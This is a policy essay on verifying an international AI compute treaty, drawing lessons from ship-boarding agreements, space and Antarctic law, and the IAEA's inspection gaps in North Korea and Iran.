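In December 2002 a Spanish frigate stopped the freighter *So San* in the Arabian Sea, and a boarding party found 15 North Korean missiles under sacks of cement (Ahlström 2005, *The Proliferation Security Initiative*). The ship was registered in Cambodia, but accounts differ on whether it was flying a Cambodian flag. The Spanish navy had a much better case for boarding if the ship was flying no flag. Yemen had bought the missiles legally, and the United States let the delivery go ahead.

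The next year, the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which governments cooperate to stop shipments related to weapons of mass destruction. The initiative has no secretariat, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*, and it did not create a general right to board ships. The United States instead negotiated boarding agreements with flag states one by one. It began with Liberia and Panama in 2004 and later signed with nine others.

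Under these agreements, as the US State Department describes them, a government that suspects a ship first asks the other government to confirm the ship's nationality and then, if needed, to authorise boarding, a search and possibly detention. The Arms Control Association reported that under the agreements with Liberia and Panama, two hours without a reply counts as consent. The same rule applies in reverse, so Liberia could ask to board an American ship.

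If Norway and Singapore had such an agreement for AI, Norway could request permission at eight in the morning and board the barge at ten if Singapore had not replied. The two-hour rule therefore prevents a flag state from delaying an inspection by not answering, though Singapore could still refuse within the two hours.

A 2005 protocol to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts against the Safety of Maritime Navigation, the main treaty on crimes against shipping, extends this approach to many states at once. It criminalises carrying certain weapons and related materials by sea. A member state that suspects a ship can ask the flag state for permission to board, and the flag state can agree, search the ship itself, join the search or refuse. A state may also declare in advance that four hours without an answer counts as consent, or that others may board its ships without asking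 each time. The second declaration would suit an AI inspectorate best, because the flag state would have consented before anyone suspected a particular ship.

Neither the protocol nor the American agreements cover AI chips. A new treaty would have to add them, perhaps for any ship with more computing power than a set threshold. But the operator chooses the ship's flag, and shipowners often register in countries with low fees and light rules. In 2004, nearly 5,000 ocean-going ships were on Panama's register and about 1,500 on Liberia's. A company that disliked inspections could move its barge to the register of a state that had not joined the treaty. Article 92 bans a change of flag during a voyage, except after a real change of ownership or registry, but that exception would allow most of what a determined operator would want to do.

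In 2017, the Security Council took a stricter approach to ships suspected of carrying banned North Korean goods. It called on states to inspect them on the high seas with the flag state's consent. If the flag state refused, it had to send the ship to a suitable port for inspection. An AI treaty could copy this rule for its own members. The flag state would still decide who could board at sea, but refusing would only move the inspection to port. A towed barge moves slowly, however, so the operator might have several days to delete records before it reached port.

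Any warship may board a ship without nationality to examine it. McDonough Monroy argues that every state could also enforce its own laws on board. Some governments, including the American one, take a similar view, but others think a state needs some additional link to the ship before it can prosecute anyone. Either way, if someone built a barge like Del Complex's and no state registered it, it would be easier to inspect lawfully than almost any other data centre.

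A data centre on a government ship would be the hardest to inspect. Ships that a state owns or operates, and uses only for non-commercial government service, have complete immunity on the high seas from every state but their own. They keep it in foreign waters too, so Malaysia could order a Chinese navy data ship to leave its port but could not send inspectors aboard. If China rented the chips out to paying customers, the ship would lose this immunity. An AI treaty would have to cover government ships explicitly, and the navies concerned would resist.

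An international inspectorate might want its own ships. Article 93 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not rule out ships in official service flying the flag of the United Nations, one of its specialised agencies or the IAEA. A new AI body outside the UN system would not be on that list, so its ships would probably sail under a member state's flag. Other states might then suspect that member of using the ships for its own purposes.

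### Orbit and Antarctica

Some companies want to put data centres in orbit, where solar power is almost constant. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a test satellite with a single H100. According to JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), SpaceX applied to the US communications regulator in early 2026 for a network of one million computing satellites. Because that figure comes from an application, it is weak evidence of how many SpaceX will build.

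Orbital data centres would be subject to existing space law, so the JURIST commentary's warning that they would operate in a legal vacuum is overstated. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it, much as a flag state does over a ship. States must also authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space. The United States would therefore be responsible for SpaceX's satellites, and an AI treaty that bound the United States could cover them.

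Operators would also have less choice of registry than they have at sea. Under a later convention on registration, only a launching state can register a satellite. A launching state is one that carries out or arranges the launch, or whose territory or facility is used for it. A company could not launch from Florida and register the satellite in Panama unless Panama had helped to arrange the launch.

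The commentary is right that a regulator cannot board a satellite. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty gives a right to visit only stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies, subject to reasonable notice and reciprocity. Nothing similar applies to satellites in orbit around the Earth. Inspectors would have to examine the chips at the factory or launch site, with the host state's permission. After launch, nobody could secretly remove the chips, but the operator could send them new work at any time. JURIST proposes building monitoring software into the hardware from the start.

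The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 gives inspectors far more freedom. Article VII lets each state with a vote in the treaty's meetings appoint observers, who have "complete freedom of access at any time" to all areas of Antarctica. They may enter every station, examine its equipment, and board ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading in Antarctica. The state that appoints them must tell the others their names, but no other state can reject an observer. Observers remain under their own country's jurisdiction, so the state that runs a station cannot arrest them.

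Governments have used this right since the 1960s, including to inspect their rivals. In 2020 an American team inspected a station that China was building on the coast of the Ross Sea. Visits are infrequent, partly because of the cost and the weather, and inspectors may have to depend for food or lodging on the people they are inspecting.

States could accept such open access because they gave up very little by doing so. Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, but the treaty froze the claims, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union recognised any of them. The stations were small and scientific, with few secrets. A data centre in Texas or Shenzhen is on undisputed national territory and holds far more secrets. But the deep seabed and Earth orbit lie outside every state's territory, and in late 2026 they hold hardly any AI chips. Governments would find it much easier to agree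 on free inspection there now than after companies had spent billions of dollars on hardware.

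## North Korea and Iran: what happened when inspectors were shut out

North Korea and Iran both accepted comprehensive safeguards agreements and later kept inspectors away from their most important sites. North Korea did so in stages over 16 years, in peacetime, and built nuclear weapons. Iran did so after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and the IAEA cannot say where Iran's most highly enriched uranium is now.

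### North Korea, 1993 to 2009

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. IAEA inspectors wiped dust from the equipment at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, and had it analysed. One isotope of plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the ratio of the two shows when the plutonium was separated. The ratios indicated several dates between 1989 and 1991, which suggested that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted.

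Inspectors could have used nuclear waste to work out how much more plutonium North Korea had produced than it had declared. American satellite images revealed two places at Yongbyon where the country seemed to have hidden such waste, and in February 1993 Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, calling them military sites. On 25 February the IAEA's board gave it a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea instead announced that it was leaving the NPT, which requires three months' notice. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. Inspectors have never examined the two places, so the IAEA still does not know how much plutonium North Korea had in 1992.

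In 1994, inspectors lost another way to check North Korea's account of its plutonium when the country unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor. They wanted to select certain rods and measure how long each had been inside. If the rods were newer than North Korea claimed, it must have removed an earlier load and could have taken plutonium from it. North Korea unloaded the rods so fast, and in such disorder, that nobody could make the measurement afterwards.

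That October, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze, with seals and cameras on the stored rods. The arrangement lasted until late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and the oil deliveries stopped. In December North Korea broke the seals and disabled the cameras. It ordered the inspectors out on the 27th, and they left on the 31st. The rods held enough plutonium for around half a dozen bombs, and North Korea later said it had extracted all of it.

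On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the required three months' notice in 1993, before suspending its withdrawal. Some lawyers accept this argument, while others think the notice had to start again, so that North Korea left in April 2003, and others think it never validly left. NPT members have avoided settling the question. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the Security Council demanded that it retract its withdrawal. Under all of these interpretations, North Korea was still a member when it expelled the inspectors on 27 December 2002. An AI treaty could prevent the same argument by stating that a state cancels its notice of withdrawal if it suspends it.

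Inspectors returned in July 2007 under a new agreement among six countries, but only to confirm that North Korea had shut down its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon. In April 2009 the Security Council criticised a North Korean rocket launch, and North Korea told the inspectors to remove their equipment and go. They left on 16 April, and North Korea tested its second nuclear bomb on 25 May.

In November 2010, North Korea showed a group of American scientists a plant at Yongbyon that it said held 2,000 working centrifuges for enriching uranium. It had apparently installed them in the 19 months since the inspectors left. No IAEA inspector has been back since 2009.

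### Iran, June 2025 to December 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency arranged to visit it on the 13th, but Israel started bombing Iran that day. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on the 22nd, and the attacks ended two days later.

According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency stopped work in Iran when the bombing began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. Iran did not expel them. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* says Iran asked them to leave because the agency had not condemned the strikes, but the agency's own reports do not support this. The difference matters in law because withdrawing inspectors does not amount to accusing anyone of a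 breach.

In the IAEA's view, the breach came afterwards. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, under which inspections need the approval of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. The agency replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Under a settled rule of international law, a state cannot use its own legislation to justify breaking a treaty.

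On 9 September Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an understanding in Cairo on how inspections would resume at all declared sites, including the bombed ones. World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation* quotes Grossi as saying that Iran would follow its new internal procedures and that neither side's treaty rights had changed. Iran could therefore tell its parliament that the law still applied, while Grossi could tell his board that the safeguards agreement was also still in force.

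The understanding worked only at undamaged sites. IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran* reports that Grossi welcomed Iran's cooperation at nearly all the undamaged sites in Tehran. But Iran never sent the report it owed on the bombed sites and the uranium in them. On 20 October, Ali Larijani, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, called the understanding cancelled, JNS reported. On 20 November the board passed a resolution that again demanded information and access, and Iran formally ended the understanding the same day, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

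This deprived the inspectors of the only agreed procedure for the bombed sites, but it did not end inspections elsewhere. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) describes further visits to undamaged sites in the following months, the last on 15 February 2026.

On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped all its work there. It returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, on 1 June. On 17 June Donald Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum with a plan to dilute the enriched uranium inside Iran under IAEA supervision. A week later Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Trump declared the memorandum dead on 8 July, and on 19 July Iran said it was taking countermeasures. The Iranian news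 site Tabnak, which published a Persian text of the agency's November report, adds that inspectors could not get into a research reactor and a laboratory in Tehran, despite repeated notices. Both were undamaged in 2025, and inspectors had visited them that autumn.

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, counting Bushehr's reactor and two units under construction as three. Thirteen came through the 2025 strikes undamaged.

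| Date | What had just happened | Facilities inspectors reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early June 2025 | Nothing unusual | Inspections somewhere in Iran almost daily |
| End of June 2025 | The IAEA withdrew its staff | None |
| Late August 2025 | Iran's law was in force | Bushehr |
| Mid-November 2025 | The Cairo understanding | 7 of the 13 undamaged, none of the other 9 |
| 27 February 2026 | Iran had ended the understanding | 12 of the 13 undamaged at least once, none of the other 9 |
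| March 2026 | The new war | None |
| June 2026 | Talks during the war | Bushehr |
| September and October 2026 | The board had referred Iran to the Security Council | Bushehr |

By February 2026, the only undamaged facility inspectors had not visited was a construction site with no nuclear material. Bushehr, the only site they could still visit that autumn, uses Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5% and is the least relevant to concerns about a bomb. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) says the IAEA counted only one visit since June 2025, but the agency's reports list well over a dozen inspections.

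On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, said the IAEA could not demand inspections of threatened sites while it refused to condemn attacks on them, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). In early December neither side appeared to have changed its position.

### The argument over who is to blame

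Iran wrote to the agency on 2 February 2026 that aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". International law excuses a state from a duty that an outside force has made materially impossible to perform, but not from one that has only become difficult or dangerous. The excuse lasts only while the obstacle remains.

That defence is strong for June 2025, when bombs were falling and the agency's own staff had stopped work. It gets weaker with each month without fighting, and it hardly applies to paperwork. Iran's agreement obliges it to report without delay on an accident or loss involving nuclear material, and Iran can send that report from an office in Tehran. On 18 February 2026 the agency offered to examine the design of the new Isfahan plant at the nuclear organisation's headquarters, without visiting the site, but Iran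 did not take up the offer.

In a joint statement in June, Britain, France, Germany and the United States argued that Iran can host inspections whenever it sees an interest in doing so (UK Government, 2026). What happened at Bushehr supports their argument, because inspectors worked there during the war even though attacks that spring had damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the four governments told the IAEA's board in November that no technical reason kept inspectors from the bombed sites.

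"No technical reason" means only that inspectors could physically get in and work, leaving aside the risk of further bombing. Grossi told Iran on 3 February that its cooperation could not depend on the removal of "perceived threats". Twenty-five days later, the United States and Israel attacked. The fighting had not fully stopped by mid-November, when American aircraft hit a missile site on an Iranian island. In Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, said that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect. He was at least partly right about how the crisis began. The board had found Iran in breach before any bombs fell, but inspectors were then still working there almost every day.

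Even if the strikes were illegal, that would not entitle Iran to keep the inspectors out. Iran owes its safeguards duties to the IAEA, which did not carry out the strikes. A state may respond to an illegal act by withholding something it owes to the state responsible, but not something it owes to others.

The demand for a condemnation has the same weakness, since no clause of the safeguards agreement makes access depend on the agency's political statements. On the day the bombing began, Grossi did remind the board of earlier resolutions in which IAEA members called any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of the UN Charter. He did not condemn Israel or the United States by name, and Iran wants a stronger statement.

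Iran's conditions have also grown. In February it asked for an end to the threats. By mid-November its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, wanted a permanent end to the war and Iran's other demands met before anyone saw the damaged sites, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. According to Savage Minds, Iran's conditions for nuclear talks with Washington included war reparations and the release of frozen assets. By then Iran appeared to be withholding access to win concessions, more than because it was unable to grant it.

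### Could inspectors' findings guide the next strike?

*Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a Jewish Press editorial hostile to Iran, reports that on 18 November Iran's mission in Vienna claimed attackers could use inspectors' information to choose targets. Iran has also accused Grossi of passing secrets about its sites to the United States and Israel, but it has published no convincing proof. The three main sites bombed in 2025 had been widely known for years, so attackers did not need a leak to find them.

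The fear makes more sense after a strike than before one. An attacker knows where it dropped its bombs but not always what survived. Inspectors in the tunnels at Isfahan would count the remaining cylinders of uranium and record their locations, the information a planner of further strikes would most want. The IAEA would report its findings to a board that includes the United States, and its confidentiality rules would do little to keep them secret. The agency's confidential report of 13 November reached Reuters the same day, as Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) shows, and Tabnak printed it.

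There is also a precedent in Iraq. In December 1998, UN inspectors left Baghdad hours before four days of American and British bombing, whose targets included Saddam Hussein's security forces. The next month, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection teams to eavesdrop on those forces. The UN team was separate from the IAEA and had closer ties to national intelligence services, but that distinction is unlikely to reassure a government under threat of attack.

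The Jewish Press replies that openness is the surest protection against attack, but the record does not support this well. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 while it was under IAEA safeguards, and the Iranian sites bombed in June 2025 were receiving inspectors that same month. Japan's nuclear plants have not been bombed, but Japan hides nothing and has no 60% uranium. Openness probably protects a state whose programme worries nobody, but when the declared programme is itself the worry, inspection confirms that the target is there.

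Inspection can continue during a war if both sides want it. IAEA staff have been at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian troops hold, since September 2022. Each new team has needed both governments' cooperation to cross the front line. In December 2024 a drone wrecked an IAEA car on the road to the plant, but the mission continued. Russia and Ukraine each gain something from having observers at a plant that could contaminate both countries, whereas Iran sees mostly risk in letting inspectors into its bombed sites.

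### What "continuity of knowledge" means for 440.9 kg of uranium

After inspectors measure a cylinder of uranium, they can seal it and point a camera at it. Months later, they can check the seal and the recording to confirm that the contents are the same, without measuring again. This unbroken record, kept for every item, is called continuity of knowledge. Once it breaks, inspectors can no longer rely on the old measurement to know what the cylinder contains.

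The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the agency made a good estimate of the other 8 kg from what Iran had told it and how fast the plants had been running.

Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, so the stock would be enough for a little over ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* gives the same number and adds that the agency and Western powers believe most of the stock survived. They are inferring this, because nobody from the agency has seen the material since the bombing.

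The stock is also small enough that a single lorry could have carried all of it. Iran kept it as uranium hexafluoride, which weighs about 650 kg including the fluorine. In early 2026 the agency saw regular traffic on satellite images around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but it could not tell from the images what the vehicles were doing.

The agency's target is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, because a state could quickly turn the material into a weapon. By the board meeting of 18 November 2026, the gap was 523 days, about 17 times as long.

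Inspectors could still recover much of the knowledge they lost if Iran let them in. If they measured all the cylinders and found 440.9 kg of uranium at 60%, they could be fairly sure that Iran had not used any, even if lorries had moved it. If they found only 400 kg, the missing 40.9 kg would contain 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost exactly one significant quantity. Iran might say that a cylinder had burst in the bombing, or that some were under the rubble. Either could be true, and inspectors would need to dig and take samples for a long time to find out. They might never be certain, as with the plutonium North Korea produced before 1992.

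### The same gap in a data centre

If a government declared a data centre with 10,000 H100s and then shut inspectors out for 523 days, the chips would have been in use every day, unlike uranium stored in a tunnel. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, they could have done about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for 180 training runs at the limit in the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues.

A gap in inspections would matter much sooner at this data centre than at a nuclear site. The IAEA bases its one-month target on how long a state needs to make a weapon from the material. The closest equivalent here is the time the data centre needs for a banned training run, which is 1.2 days for 10,000 H100s, according to the draft. A gap 17 times that long would last about three weeks, and a government could cause one through a dispute over visas, without a war.

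Inspectors who were let back into a data centre could at least count the chips, which are much harder to carry off than Iran's uranium. They could use serial numbers to check whether the chips were the same ones as before, but not whether the chips had been moved elsewhere for a year and then returned.

Some chips would be missing only because they had broken. If 5% failed each year, the operator would have replaced about 700 of the 10,000 by the time the inspectors returned. A list of missing serial numbers would not show whether a chip had been thrown away or moved to a secret site. Seven hundred working H100s could finish a banned run in about 17 days at the faster speed assumed earlier. A treaty should therefore make operators keep their dead chips until an inspector has seen them, which is cheap and needs no new technology.

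Iran's arguments would apply to AI almost unchanged. If someone bombed a data centre, the government could say that any missing chips had burned. Inspectors would have to search the wreckage for them, and the government might refuse on the ground that the site was still under threat.

An old gap in the count of chips matters less every year unless the state refuses inspection again, because a chip that vanished in 2026 will probably be far behind the newest ones in 2030. Iran's uranium stock, by contrast, will be as dangerous in 2040 as it is now, since uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years.

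Models are the worst case, because inspectors cannot make up for a gap in access by recounting. Before the gap, they could record a digital fingerprint of a model's file, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. Afterwards, they could use it to confirm that the same file was still there. But copying a file does not change it, so the fingerprint would still match even if the operator had sent copies to ten other buildings. No inventory would list a model that the operator had trained during the gap, either. Later visits could not establish how many copies existed, and I doubt that inspectors could have known this even before the gap.

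A treaty that tried to track models the way the IAEA tracks uranium would therefore fail the first time inspections were interrupted, if not earlier. But a copied model has to be run to be of any use, and running a large one for many users takes a lot of chips. Recounting the chips when inspections resumed would at least limit how much a government could use copies that inspectors could not find.

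### Would a register of data centres become a target list?

Events in Iran since 2025 would give a government more reason to fear the draft AI treaty's combination of a chip register and a right to attack as a last resort.

For large commercial data centres, the register would reveal very little that isn't already public. Companies announce them, local newspapers cover the planning disputes, and the cooling equipment and substations are visible in satellite images. Richardson and colleagues compiled their list of 775 projects from public sources. Attackers have also hit data centres without the help of a register. In March 2026 Amazon reported that drones had damaged its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the war with Iran.

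The register would reveal more about small clusters, military sites and anything a government had built underground. Visits would add details that a satellite misses, such as which of ten halls holds the newest chips. After an attack, a recount would show which chips had survived, so the strongest part of Iran's complaint would also apply to data centres. A government that feared the United States or China would have a better reason than Iran has to say that inspection helps the enemy, because the draft treaty entitles both countries to everything the inspectorate learns.

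Iran declared that it had a new plant at Isfahan, but 17 months later the IAEA still did not know exactly where it was. Eslami says Iran built underground sites because of the threat of American and Israeli attack. A government that feared an attack on its data centres could likewise declare how many chips it has without saying where they are.

One partial answer is a sealed list. The government would write down every site, turn each entry into a digital fingerprint and give the inspectorate only the fingerprints. When inspectors picked an entry, the government would have to reveal it, and the inspectors could check it against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed it. If they visited ten sites out of a hundred, the other 90 would stay secret. This would not catch a site that the government had left off the list, and it would be pointless for a campus that everyone can see.

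India and Pakistan, by contrast, agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of where those facilities are. They continued to do so after they fought in May 2025. The agreement provides for no inspections, so each country relies on the other to list its facilities honestly. They share the locations because the same agreement forbids them to attack those sites. The draft AI treaty would have governments disclose the locations of their data centres while keeping the option of attacking them. That threat is meant to deter cheating, and perhaps it would, but it would also give every government that felt threatened a reason to leave its most important data centre off the register.

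## What other states can do after a refusal

A state that keeps inspectors out faces no automatic penalty. Other governments first have to agree that it has broken an obligation, and then on what to do about it. In nuclear cases this has taken months or years, and a government friendly to the offender can often block any action.

### From a refused visit to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who must pass the report to the board. The board calls on the state to correct the breach immediately and reports the breach to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not correct it within a reasonable time, the board can cut off the agency's technical aid and ask for equipment back, and the members can suspend the state's membership rights.

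Those penalties rarely hurt much. In June 1994 the board stopped most technical aid to North Korea, which left the agency three days later.

The board can find a state non-compliant by a simple majority of the members voting for or against, and no state has a veto. But the members are governments, and they have some discretion. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium, some of it to 77%. The board expressed serious concern but did not find the country non-compliant. That was defensible because the amount was trivial and South Korea cooperated, though the board might have treated a country with fewer allies more harshly.

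The board can also tell the Council that the agency cannot rule out diversion, which does not require proof that the state cheated. An AI inspectorate would probably need this route more than the first, because inspectors who never got into a data centre would have little evidence of what happened there. A treaty could make the step automatic. For example, if inspectors were still outside after three days, the inspectorate would have to announce that it could not verify the site, whatever its member governments thought.

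The table shows how long each step has taken with Iran.

| Step | Who decides | Iran's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding of non-compliance | Majority of the IAEA board | 12 June 2025: 19 for, 3 against, 11 abstaining |
| Report to the Security Council | Majority of the IAEA board | 9 September 2026: 23 for, 3 against, 8 abstaining |
| Binding demand or new sanctions | Nine of the Council's 15 members, with no veto | No sign of either by early December 2026 |

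The IAEA board took 454 days to go from its finding against Iran to referring Iran to the UN Security Council. (The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026, apparently by mistake.) The finding concerned Iran's failure to explain old uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*, an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. China, Russia and Niger voted against the referral, and one of the board's 35 members could not vote because it had not paid its dues.

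### What the Council has done since September 2026

The board had reported Iran to the Security Council once before, in February 2006. Russia and China voted for that referral. Within a year, the Council had ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when it refused. In 2026, Russia and China instead joined Iran in stating that the new referral had no legal basis.

The day after the referral, Russia and China were also resisting a push to revive the Council's Iran sanctions committee, Massoud (2026) reported in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*. On 17 September they vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate of the expert panel that was supposed to monitor the sanctions. Eleven members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. Nichols (2026) points out in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions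 on Iran* that the panel had existed only on paper for the past year, because the Council has to agree on its members by consensus and could not.

The referral led the Council to hear Rafael Grossi on 27 October. Russia and China voted against holding the discussion but lost by 11 votes to 2, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). They could not veto it because the veto does not apply to procedural decisions. Grossi's inspectors had still not got into the bombed sites, and he told the Council that his agency still could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* reports that he proposed returning to the Cairo understanding of 2025.

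Iran now denies that the Council has any role. In a letter of 2 December, quoted in Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026), it argued that the Council's 2015 resolution on its nuclear programme had expired in October 2025 and that even meetings about carrying it out no longer had a legal basis. Russia and China take a similar view of the resolution, and at the IAEA board in November they also backed Iran's position on access. Al-Manar, Hezbollah's Lebanese broadcaster, quotes a joint statement in *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* that makes the full return of inspectors conditional on something no inspectorate could give, credible assurances that nobody will attack or threaten Iran again.

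### The veto, and one attempt to get round it

The UN Charter requires a state involved in a dispute to abstain when the Security Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or the use of force. If the United States refused AI inspectors, it could therefore veto sanctions against itself.

A permanent member can protect its friends in the same way, even before any vote on punishment. In November 2017 Russia ended the joint OPCW-UN panel on Syria, weeks after the panel had blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack. In 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Kenyon (2026) notes in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* that the North Korea panel had been documenting Russia's own violations. A permanent member could also end an AI inspectorate this way if the Council had to renew the inspectorate's mandate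 regularly.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way round the veto, known as snapback. The deal lifted UN sanctions, but any of the governments that had negotiated it with Iran could complain to the Council of "significant non-performance". The sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Since a veto could only defeat that resolution, no permanent member could use one to block the sanctions' return.

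Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025. A resolution to continue the sanctions relief for Iran failed in September, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China argue that the three countries had no right to start the process. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*, the sanctions still bind every UN member. But Russia and China do not recognise them, and the Security Council has no panel to report on who is breaking them.

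Snapback restored the sanctions without a vote, but the people who were to monitor them still needed everyone's agreement. A similar clause in an AI treaty should cover the monitors too, so that their work continues unless members vote to stop it.

Governments can also act outside the Council. The General Assembly has to hold a debate after every veto, but it can only make recommendations. In the debate on 1 October, the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said the United States would form its own multilateral panel on Iran but did not explain how it would work, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. Eleven countries had already set up a team of this kind for North Korea in 2024. That team can publish evidence, but it cannot oblige China to act on it.

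If the United States or China refused AI inspectors, the most likely consequence would be retaliation by the other. Under the general law of treaties, when one side commits a serious breach, the other may suspend its own obligations. China could therefore answer an American refusal by resuming large training runs. This threat might be enough to keep both sides complying, but if either carried it out, the limits that inspectors were meant to verify would no longer be in force.

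### Leaving the treaty

A state that expects to be found in breach can also leave the NPT. Article X lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It has to explain those events to the other members and the Security Council, but nobody has the power to reject the explanation. Once the state withdraws, its comprehensive safeguards agreement lapses.

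Withdrawal does not cancel earlier breaches. The Security Council confirmed this in Resolution 1887 of 2009, which also encouraged governments that export nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand it back if the buyer leaves the treaty. Chip exporters could write the same right into their contracts, or lease the chips instead of selling them. Under either arrangement, it would be hard to recover 50,000 chips from a government that had just expelled the inspectors.

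Three months is also long enough for a government to buy chips and prepare a large training run for the day after it leaves, though the treaty's limits would still apply during the notice period. A year's notice, with inspectors present throughout, would give other governments more time to respond. But states are warier of joining a treaty that is hard to leave, and reluctant governments often sign only if it has an exit clause.

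### Compelled inspection in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Iraq is the main case in which the Security Council forced a state to accept intrusive inspections. After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Council adopted Resolution 687 in April 1991. It ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 km and anything it could use to make nuclear weapons. The IAEA handled the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. A ban on Iraqi oil exports would stay in place until the Council was satisfied that Iraq had complied.

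Iraq accepted inspections but then obstructed them. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots over inspectors trying to photograph lorries carrying enrichment equipment. In September Iraq kept 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they would not hand back documents about the nuclear weapons programme.

The inspectors still achieved a great deal. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 filled and empty chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. By early 1994 the IAEA had removed all known nuclear material that Iraq could have used directly in a bomb. Iraq hid its biological weapons until 1995, when inspectors questioned its imports of bacterial growth medium and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law then defected, forcing it to admit to them.

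By 1997 the Council was less united. In November it banned foreign travel by Iraqi officials who had obstructed inspections, and Iraq expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors the next day. The inspectors returned, but Iraq stopped cooperating again in 1998. UNSCOM withdrew that December, just before the American and British bombing, and Iraq then kept weapons inspectors out for nearly four years.

Reports in January 1999 that American intelligence had spied on Iraq through UNSCOM led to the end of the organisation. UNSCOM had relied heavily on staff, equipment and analysis from a few governments, so it had limited control over what those governments did with its access. In December 1999 the Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees.

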